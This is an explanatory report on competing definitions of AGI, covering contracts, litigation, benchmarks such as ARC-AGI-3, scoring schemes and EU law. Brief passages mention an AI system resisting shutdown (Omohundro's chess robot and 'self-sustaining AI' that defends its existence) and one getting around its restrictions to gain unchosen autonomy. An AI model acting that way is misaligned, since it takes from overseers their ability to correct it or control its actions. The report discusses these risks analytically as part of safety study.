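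OpenAI and Microsoft took the question of whether AGI had been achieved out of their contract. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a maximum total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and it is hard to see what else it could mean.

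The payments and the licence now run to fixed dates, so nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived. This protects Microsoft from losing its payments to an early declaration. OpenAI, in turn, can sell through any cloud provider, and a sceptical panel can no longer keep it paying indefinitely. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, a year's disagreement about the meaning of AGI would have affected $10 billion in payments for every $50 billion that OpenAI took in.

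### Musk's suit

Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, but Elon Musk accused OpenAI of having a reason never to declare it. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, donated about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, claiming that OpenAI had broken an agreement to develop AGI for the public as a non-profit. In *Complaint* (2024), Musk alleged that the board had become too close to Microsoft and would "have every reason to delay" a finding of AGI. He compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie* because both would always be a day away.

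He asked the court to rule that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. As evidence, he cited its exam results: the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the 99th on the verbal section of a graduate admissions test, and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also cited Microsoft's researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

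This evidence was weak under the charter's definition. Exam results don't measure autonomy, and Musk argued only that GPT-4 beat people at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", while the charter requires "most" such work. The researchers' word "incomplete" also weakened the case. But elsewhere in the complaint, Musk described AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human. The case for GPT-4 was much stronger under that description, so whether it counted as AGI depended heavily on which definition the court chose.

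Musk tried again in federal court in August 2024, asking for a ruling on whether GPT-4 and two later versions were AGI. His complaint, which appears in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, said the defendants denied that they were. OpenAI had an interest in denying in court that AGI had arrived, but a year later its executives were reportedly close to declaring AGI, which would help the company against Microsoft. Musk had dropped the request by November 2024. The *First Amended Complaint (2024)* alleged only that OpenAI's technology had "approached marketable AGI", and its list of remedies no longer included a ruling on any model.

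In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that the founders' emails did not amount to an express contract, but let Musk's claim of an implied one proceed, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) reported. Musk later replaced the implied-contract claim with one for unjust enrichment. The claims that the January 2026 order let him pursue were about promises and money, and none required deciding what AGI is.

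The court used the term loosely, perhaps because nothing depended on its meaning. The January order abbreviates artificial general intelligence as "AI" or "AGI", as if the two were interchangeable. In March, *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed Musk's expert, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to tell the jury that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks, but excluded his opinion that those risks could become catastrophic. In explaining why, the judge called the technology "artificial generative intelligence".

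After three weeks of testimony in spring 2026, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits of his complaint, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects had expected a judge or jury to decide what AGI means, but neither did in this case.

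### Other companies' terms

The leaders of rival companies have mostly kept the idea of very capable general AI while changing the name or the standard.

| Term | Ability required | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as Google DeepMind defines it (2025) | At least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Not required |
| "Powerful AI", Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2024) | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Required, for tasks lasting days or weeks |
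| "Transformative AI", Ben Mann of Anthropic (2025) | Could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money | Not named, though many jobs need it |
| "Humanist superintelligence", Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft (2025) | Far beyond people, often in one field such as medicine | Deliberately limited |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoided "AGI" because he found it imprecise and too close to science fiction. His substitute, "powerful AI", emphasises a system that can be left to work on a long assignment, as a good employee can. A person still gives the assignment, so the system works autonomously but does not set its own goals. The term is also close to the phrase that Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had used with Congress.

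Mann, another of Anthropic's co-founders, wanted something measurable. In his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI agent does a job and the employer then hires it without knowing it is an AI. This updates Nilsson's count of jobs, but Nilsson gave each job equal weight. In the imaginary clinic, weighting by pay would make the surgeon's job count for more than all nine clerks' jobs together.

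Suleyman's term stresses human control. The charter includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI, whereas he wants to build very capable systems that stay within limits and serve people. He introduced the term in November 2025, the month after Microsoft won the right to pursue AGI independently. The name suits a company that wants to compete without alarming its customers, but it also reflects a design choice, since a system that works only on medical diagnosis has less scope to cause harm elsewhere.

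Amodei's term requires autonomy, Google's does not, and Suleyman's treats it as something to restrict, so these terms don't show a steady move toward autonomy. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than its charter did.

### Whether the definitions serve their authors

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AGI's vagueness is useful to the people who sell it. They say definitions vary mainly to suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, or the outlook of a fringe movement. They cite the charter, the $100 billion test and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". In their view, promises of AGI help companies win public money and avoid accountability. The results they list include Stargate,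 a huge AI infrastructure project announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House had passed.

Hanna and Bender's best evidence is the profit test, since two companies appear to have defined a scientific milestone by what one owed the other. Zuckerberg's remark shows only that the term is vague. They also assert that talk of AGI helped motivate the ban on state laws, but they don't show that it changed any legislator's vote.

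*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain how vagueness could help sustain investment. Ordinary hype about a technology fades when the product disappoints, and people can see whether a narrowly defined product such as insulin works. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Nobody can check that promise now, so investors can keep believing it. The paper points out that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology startup while the meaning of AGI, and even its feasibility, remained in dispute. But the paper is theoretical, and OpenAI's products, which hundreds of millions of people used, could also explain the funding.

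Evidence from Musk's suit supports the critics in one respect. OpenAI was still a non-profit when it published the charter in April 2018, but its leaders were already thinking about profit. According to the January 2026 order, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in private notes in November 2017 that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Altman shared plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft in March 2018.

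However, a company acting purely for profit would not promise to stop competing and help a rival, as the charter does. The history of the clause also supports the criticism less well than the profit test alone does. The term's vagueness served OpenAI in 2019 but threatened Microsoft, and the two companies spent years trying to limit that vagueness before they gave up on the term. Fletcher and Khan suggest that the threshold may have rewarded both companies for delaying a declaration of AGI and keeping their models' abilities unclear. That is plausible for Microsoft, but OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration.

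A defender of the term can reply that scientists often study things they cannot define exactly. Biologists study life without agreeing on whether viruses are alive. Fletcher and Khan, who criticise the companies' definitions, accept that research definitions "narrow the field of possible meanings". Researchers from different traditions emphasise learning, adapting and applying knowledge in unfamiliar situations. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, neither calculating quickly nor earning $100 billion is enough to make a system intelligent.

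This is a good defence of AGI as a research aim, because researchers can make progress toward more adaptable systems without agreeing on where to stop, and they lose little if they disagree about a borderline case. It is a weaker defence of using the term in a contract or a company's promise, where somebody has to decide on a particular day whether AGI has been achieved. Fletcher and Khan conclude that AGI is better treated as a contested area of research than as a milestone that the "winning" vendor can declare.

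## Attempts to define AGI by tests, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft never published a test for AGI, but researchers have proposed several since 2019. Most measure what a system can do but not its autonomy. One exception, introduced in 2026, is a set of computer games in which a system has to act for long stretches without instructions.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that his field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at tasks such as chess, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data or writing the solution into the program. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start. If two programs both win 80% of their hands at an unfamiliar card game, one after a million practice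 hands and the other after twenty, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure the second is far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, credits an agent for its rewards regardless of how much its designers told it beforehand.

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs his tests. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The definition doesn't include autonomy, goals or economic effect.

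The original test consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new "before" grid. In an easy puzzle, the "before" grids might contain blue outlines and the "after" grids the same outlines filled in with red. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers is little help. The puzzles need no language or general knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

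*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the organisers checked that people could solve the puzzles. Two people tried the hidden tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the final set included only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. A puzzle could therefore stay in even if eight out of ten people failed it. Humans can collectively solve all of ARC-AGI-2, but one person might score much lower.

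ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the format in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed moves. Nobody tells it what the colours represent, what the moves do or how to win. If it tries "up" and one small square shifts by a cell, that square is probably the player. Next it might find that touching a yellow cell opens a gap in a wall, and after enough experiments it can plan a route to what it guesses is the exit.

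A system gets full marks only if it finishes every level in no more moves than people need. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. If that median is 40, a system that needs 80 moves loses marks even if it finishes the level.

A system needs some autonomy to pass ARC-AGI-3, though ARC Prize's definition of AGI doesn't require any. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, together with exploration, modelling and planning. But each game's designers decided what counts as winning, so the system only has to discover their goal and would score badly if it chose its own.

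### ARC scores and the software around the model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model keep notes. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories, using features the model's developer built.

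| Date | System | Test | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Contest limits on computing power |
| March 2026 | Best leading model | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% | Official harness |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | Official harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
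| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | Standard harness |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Provider Adapter |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Contest limits on computing power |

The argument about harnesses began in July 2026 with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, did badly at simple games. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The two settings OpenAI enabled kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

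The 7.8% was a poor guide to what the model could do in ordinary use, since even a person would do badly at most games if they forgot every thought after each move. But if every company used its own harness, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses and published both results, 62.7% in the official Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% spread much further. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness. Constantin's most striking evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

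Even so, that article's title overstates the case. OpenAI's two settings do much the same as the Provider Adapter, but they only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, so a harness alone can't explain 99.9%. On ARC Prize's own setup, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol.

The same caution applies to GPT-6.2 Astra. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) called it the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it did so with the Provider Adapter. It scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

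A harness can also get much more out of existing models. Zeng and colleagues had models write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. When Opus scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran it with Fable and kept the better result, whereas the human baseline comes from people seeing a game for the first time.

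ARC Prize's definition requires a system to be as efficient as a person, but efficiency could mean several things, including learning from less experience and costing less money. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, learned from less experience than people did. It needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run cost $17,332, and people were much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 for each game they tried and $5 more for each they completed, so the same money would have covered more than 900 completed games.

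An obvious objection to defining AGI by a test is that tests become less useful as AI systems master them. ARC Prize reported a best score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in its 2025 contest. Faisal reports that a year later four teams passed 85%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games, but they no longer do.

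ARC Prize replies that it designed the series to change as AI improves. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, for its next tests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also denied that the score proved AGI and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

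Replacing a test whenever systems master it makes sense for researchers, who want to find out what abilities systems still lack, but it would not work in a contract. If OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, Microsoft could have lost its rights in November 2026 because of a result that the test's designers don't consider proof of AGI.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 some researchers argued that language models already showed general intelligence, so no new test was needed. That March, a team at Microsoft Research led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. The team worried that standard benchmarks might have been in the model's training data, so they made up unusual tasks. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, and to explain how to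 stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 drew a recognisable unicorn and suggested laying out the eggs in rows on the book, with the laptop on top.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 Microsoft Research paper, called GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI, but also found that it was bad at planning ahead and did not keep learning from experience. Musk later cited the paper's description of GPT-4 as an early AGI in his complaint against OpenAI.

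That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, went further in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued, as Morris and colleagues summarise it, that generality is the key property of AGI and that the leading models already had it. The models could discuss almost any topic, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, and learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

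The two sides disagreed much less about what GPT-4 could do than about whether that should count as AGI. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but argued that a system must also perform well, so a model that can write code and do mathematics but is often wrong does not yet qualify. A defender of the essay could answer that people make mistakes too, and that nobody concludes a student lacks general intelligence because they failed an algebra exam.

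Chollet's measure suggests a different objection, that the unicorn drawing demonstrates a skill but not how much experience the model needed to acquire it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so readers couldn't check how unfamiliar the "odd" tasks were to the model.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues published "Levels of AGI", a scale that accommodates both sides of this dispute. They compared nine existing descriptions of AGI, from the Turing test to the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig essay, and drew up six principles for a useful definition.

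1. It should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. A machine doesn't have to be conscious or work like a brain.
2. It should require both generality and performance.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. It should require only the potential to do a task, not actual use.
5. Its test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score automatically.
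6. It should describe stages on the way to AGI and not just one finishing line.

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Below the lowest grade for AI is a "No AI" level for things like calculators.

| Performance level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
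| Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system's level depends on how well it does at most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, so they rated it Emerging overall. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that a 2025 update of their paper still rated the best systems Emerging. The update came before GPT-6 Astra.

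Todd defends the grid's comparison with skilled adults by arguing that employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random. A model that translates Finnish better than the average person may be useless to a publisher, because the average person knows no Finnish. ARC Prize recruited its testers without regard to skill. That makes sense for unfamiliar games, at which nobody is an expert, but it means that "better than humans" on ARC-AGI-3 and "Competent" on the DeepMind grid are comparisons with different groups of people.

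Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, also with six levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything without AI. In the next four, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker; a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a pile of documents; an equal collaborator; and an expert that leads the work while a person gives feedback. At the highest level, AI is an agent that works fully autonomously.

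"Levels of AGI" leaves its scale of autonomy out of its definition of AGI because designers and users decide how much autonomy a capable system gets. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone learning to drive will still need one that doesn't. If the definition included autonomy, the same model could count as AGI in one product and not in another.

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition but include it in their discussion of risk, linking each kind of risk to a level of performance, a level of autonomy, or both. Below the Expert level of performance, they expect most harm to come from people who misuse AI or make mistakes with it. Systems at the Expert level could displace many workers, and extreme risks become most likely at the top two levels. On the autonomy scale, AI tools may cause people to lose skills, people may trust AI consultants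 too much, and AI agents bring the risks of misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended) and concentrated power.

A policymaker who used this scheme would therefore ask what a system can do and how much people let it do alone, which is more informative than asking whether it is AGI. The scheme's weakness is that it assumes people set the level of autonomy and that it stays where they set it. A system that got around its restrictions would have more autonomy than anyone had chosen. Morris and colleagues also write that a system at the top autonomy level is, by implication, one that can behave well without constant oversight. The scale has no obvious place for a system that works entirely alone and behaves badly, the case that worries many safety researchers most.

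The scheme also came without a test, because Morris and colleagues thought that the choice of tasks needed many more people and disciplines.

### A score out of 100

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors supplied a list of tasks, a reference person and a scoring rule in *A Definition of AGI*. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built over decades using factor analysis. This statistical method identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on reading comprehension tests, both tests may depend on a shared ability.

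The definition has ten such abilities, each worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
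| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
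| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning has up to 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 got 7 points in this domain, with full marks except on induction, where it got 2, and adapting to an unstated rule, where it got 0. Its scores in the ten domains add up to 57.

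Adding up the domain scores can hide a complete failure in one domain. A system that scores 9 in each of the ten domains totals 90, but so does one that scores 10 in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage, even though the second system can't remember today what its user taught it yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia, warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

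*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contains a proposal for changing the way the scores are combined. It uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, written as fractions of the maximum, and p controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. If p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. If p is 1/2, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which penalises uneven scores. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero.

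| System | p = 1 | p = 1/2 | p near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in every domain | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 in nine domains, 0 in one | 90% | 81% | 0% |

Combining the results over a range of values of p gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%, compared with 58% in early versions of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper. The combined score reveals a missing ability more clearly, but someone still has to choose which values of p to include.

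The score also depends on the choice to weight all ten domains equally. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 44. If memory storage didn't count, the total would rise to 63. Aguilera Briones argues that the underlying theory can't settle how to weight the domains, because it wasn't written to decide whether a machine is AGI, and that anyone who uses the score should disclose the choices behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that these are one option among many.

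A deeper difficulty is that the theory describes people, whose abilities tend to go together, so an average summarizes a person fairly well. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult, so its average leaves out much more. Two years earlier, Morris and colleagues had warned that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit machines before using them as benchmarks.

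The standard is also higher than the words "well-educated adult" suggest. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Many graduates would miss all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything tested, not somebody with a college degree. Many people would therefore also fall short of general intelligence by this definition.

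The definition handles saturation better than ARC-AGI does. It specifies tasks, such as recalling the plot of a film after a delay, and testers can use the best questions available at the time. They can also rephrase questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. But testers have to make more judgements, so two of them could give the same model different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strong ability to cover for a missing one, as when developers put a whole project into a model's working memory because it can't store anything for longer. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that learns during ARC-AGI-3 by writing the rules it has confirmed into files and reading them back later. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. ARC Prize regards this as a system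 that learns new games, but under the Hendrycks definition it could be a workaround for a model with no long-term memory.

Autonomy hardly appears in the definition. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, and no task requires long unsupervised work. Hendrycks and colleagues use separate terms for AI that could operate indefinitely and defend its own existence ("self-sustaining AI") and AI that could do all the research needed to build its successors ("recursive AI"). Steve Omohundro, a co-author, had argued in 2008 that an advanced chess robot would resist being switched off. He could endorse a definition without autonomy or goals because it leaves those dangers to be tracked under other names. Aguilera Briones complains that the definition doesn't make explicit whether answering prompts is enough.

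Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 the web page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for GPT-6 Astra or other recent models.

### Whether researchers should aim at AGI at all

Better tests would not satisfy critics who think AGI is the wrong target. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that pursuing one vague goal makes science worse and research narrower. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face is one of the paper's 16 authors.

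They also argue that without a precise definition of the goal, researchers can interpret almost any result as progress toward it, and no result counts against them. For example, one paper they cite treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether this resembled human imagination.

They also argue that a field can settle on a poor goal because of incentives, fashion and luck. For decades many researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. If everyone now pursues one idea of AGI, they may be neglecting the next important method in the same way.

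Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply this criticism to ARC. They argue that although its organisers want to encourage a wider variety of research, in practice ARC becomes another leaderboard for people to compete on, with extra publicity. Frieder's highly ranked entry gives their argument some support. It relied on many engineering improvements, including removing parts of the model, storing its numbers with less precision and speeding up its output, and he concludes that no single component explains the result. Much of that work is about fitting a large model onto limited hardware, which has little to do with how efficiently a system learns.

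However, ARC Prize received 90 papers in 2025, up from 47 the year before, and the winning entries in 2026 are open source. This suggests that a shared target can attract new methods, even if they are all aimed at the same puzzles.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of AGI, with a wider range of people choosing them. A hospital buying software to read scans, for instance, needs to know how often the software misses a tumour, which it can't learn from an AGI score. The best reply to this recommendation is that people will keep using the term whatever researchers do. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their definition because the criteria for AGI kept shifting, which made it hard to discuss how far away AGI was. Morris and colleagues partly avoid the criticism by describing several stages and two scales, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them with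 calling for open study of the disagreements.

### What a policymaker can infer from a passed test

A model that scores 100% on a test with "AGI" in its name has done the test's tasks, running with particular software, at least as well as a particular group of people. If the developer had no access to the test questions beforehand, the model probably also does well at other tasks of the same kind. It may still not be AGI under another definition, which is a reason to compare a system with several proposed tests, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) does for GPT-6 Astra.

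Morris and colleagues point out that failing a single task which people can typically do is enough to show that a system falls short. This holds only if the testers got the best out of the system. A regulator who saw GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July 2026 could have concluded that AI was years away from learning unfamiliar games, but Astra scored 99.9% five weeks later. A regulator worried about danger should want results from the best harness anyone has built, because a criminal or a rival state could build one too. A standard harness is fairer for deciding which company's model to buy.

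The minister also can't infer from a score how much a system will do unsupervised once a company releases it. Measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish are more informative, but how much a system does unsupervised also depends on the permissions the company and its customers give it. A labour ministry should be equally careful with the score, because Hendrycks and colleagues state that it does not directly predict automation. A model with a high total may still be too slow, too expensive or illegal to use for a given job.

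A low score also does not mean that a system is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" as AI that can design and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and note that it could arrive before AGI. A government that waited for a model to pass an AGI test before preparing for pandemic AI could be too late.

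## Official terms used in place of AGI in Europe, Britain and China, 2021 to 2026

Governments made AI policy without waiting for researchers to agree on a test for AGI. The European Union passed binding rules for "general-purpose AI", Britain held an international summit on "frontier AI", and China's leaders endorsed what translators render as either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". The European and British terms apply to models that already exist, so officials can use them without deciding whether any machine matches a person.

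### How general-purpose AI entered EU law

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It would have set strict rules for border-control software and almost none for spam filters. A program that can do many jobs didn't fit this scheme because it has no single intended use.

EU governments first dealt with the problem by exempting most such programs. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, drafted a new part on general purpose AI for the Act. Under this draft, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), whoever gave the program a specific purpose and put it on the market would count as its provider. A firm that adapted somebody else's translation engine for interviewing travellers at a border would have the provider's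 duties, and the engine's maker would not. The draft's examples of general-purpose functions, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), include speech recognition, translation and question answering, none of which requires anything like human-level ability.

France chaired the negotiations next. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes its May 2022 text, which deleted the exemption and gave some duties to the makers of general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. After ChatGPT came out that November, the European Parliament proposed separate rules for "foundation models", the large models that companies build products on. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) merged the two approaches under a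 new term, "general-purpose AI model".

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the final definition. A general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Of the five components of AGI definitions, this one includes generality and a modest level of performance, which isn't measured against people. It leaves out autonomy, goals and economic effect. As a guide, the Act's preamble suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large training set. OpenAI's GPT-2, which was not generally considered AGI, had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019.

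The EU AI Act never uses the term AGI, but Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a New Zealand government guide, describes the Act's stricter tier as a provision made "in anticipation of possible artificial general intelligence". That may have been some legislators' motive, but the Act does not make AGI a condition for the stricter tier.

One change to the definition of an AI system during the negotiations bears on self-directed goals. The Slovenian draft defined an AI system as one that works out how to achieve "human defined objectives". The final Act, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to "varying levels of autonomy". The first wording might not have covered a system pursuing a goal that no human gave it, but the second does. The second also covers systems with very little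 autonomy, so it does not single out dangerous ones.

### The tier for the most advanced models

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

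This definition compares models with each other, not with people or a level of danger. The best models would have high-impact capabilities even if every model were harmless. If ten models could each help someone make a pathogen and a much better model then appeared, the ten would no longer match the most advanced, though they would be as dangerous as before.

To avoid having to rank models by hand, legislators added a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, presumes high-impact capabilities once a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or word fragment, of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

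6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

This is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would exceed it. A provider can still try to persuade the Commission that its model does not present systemic risks.

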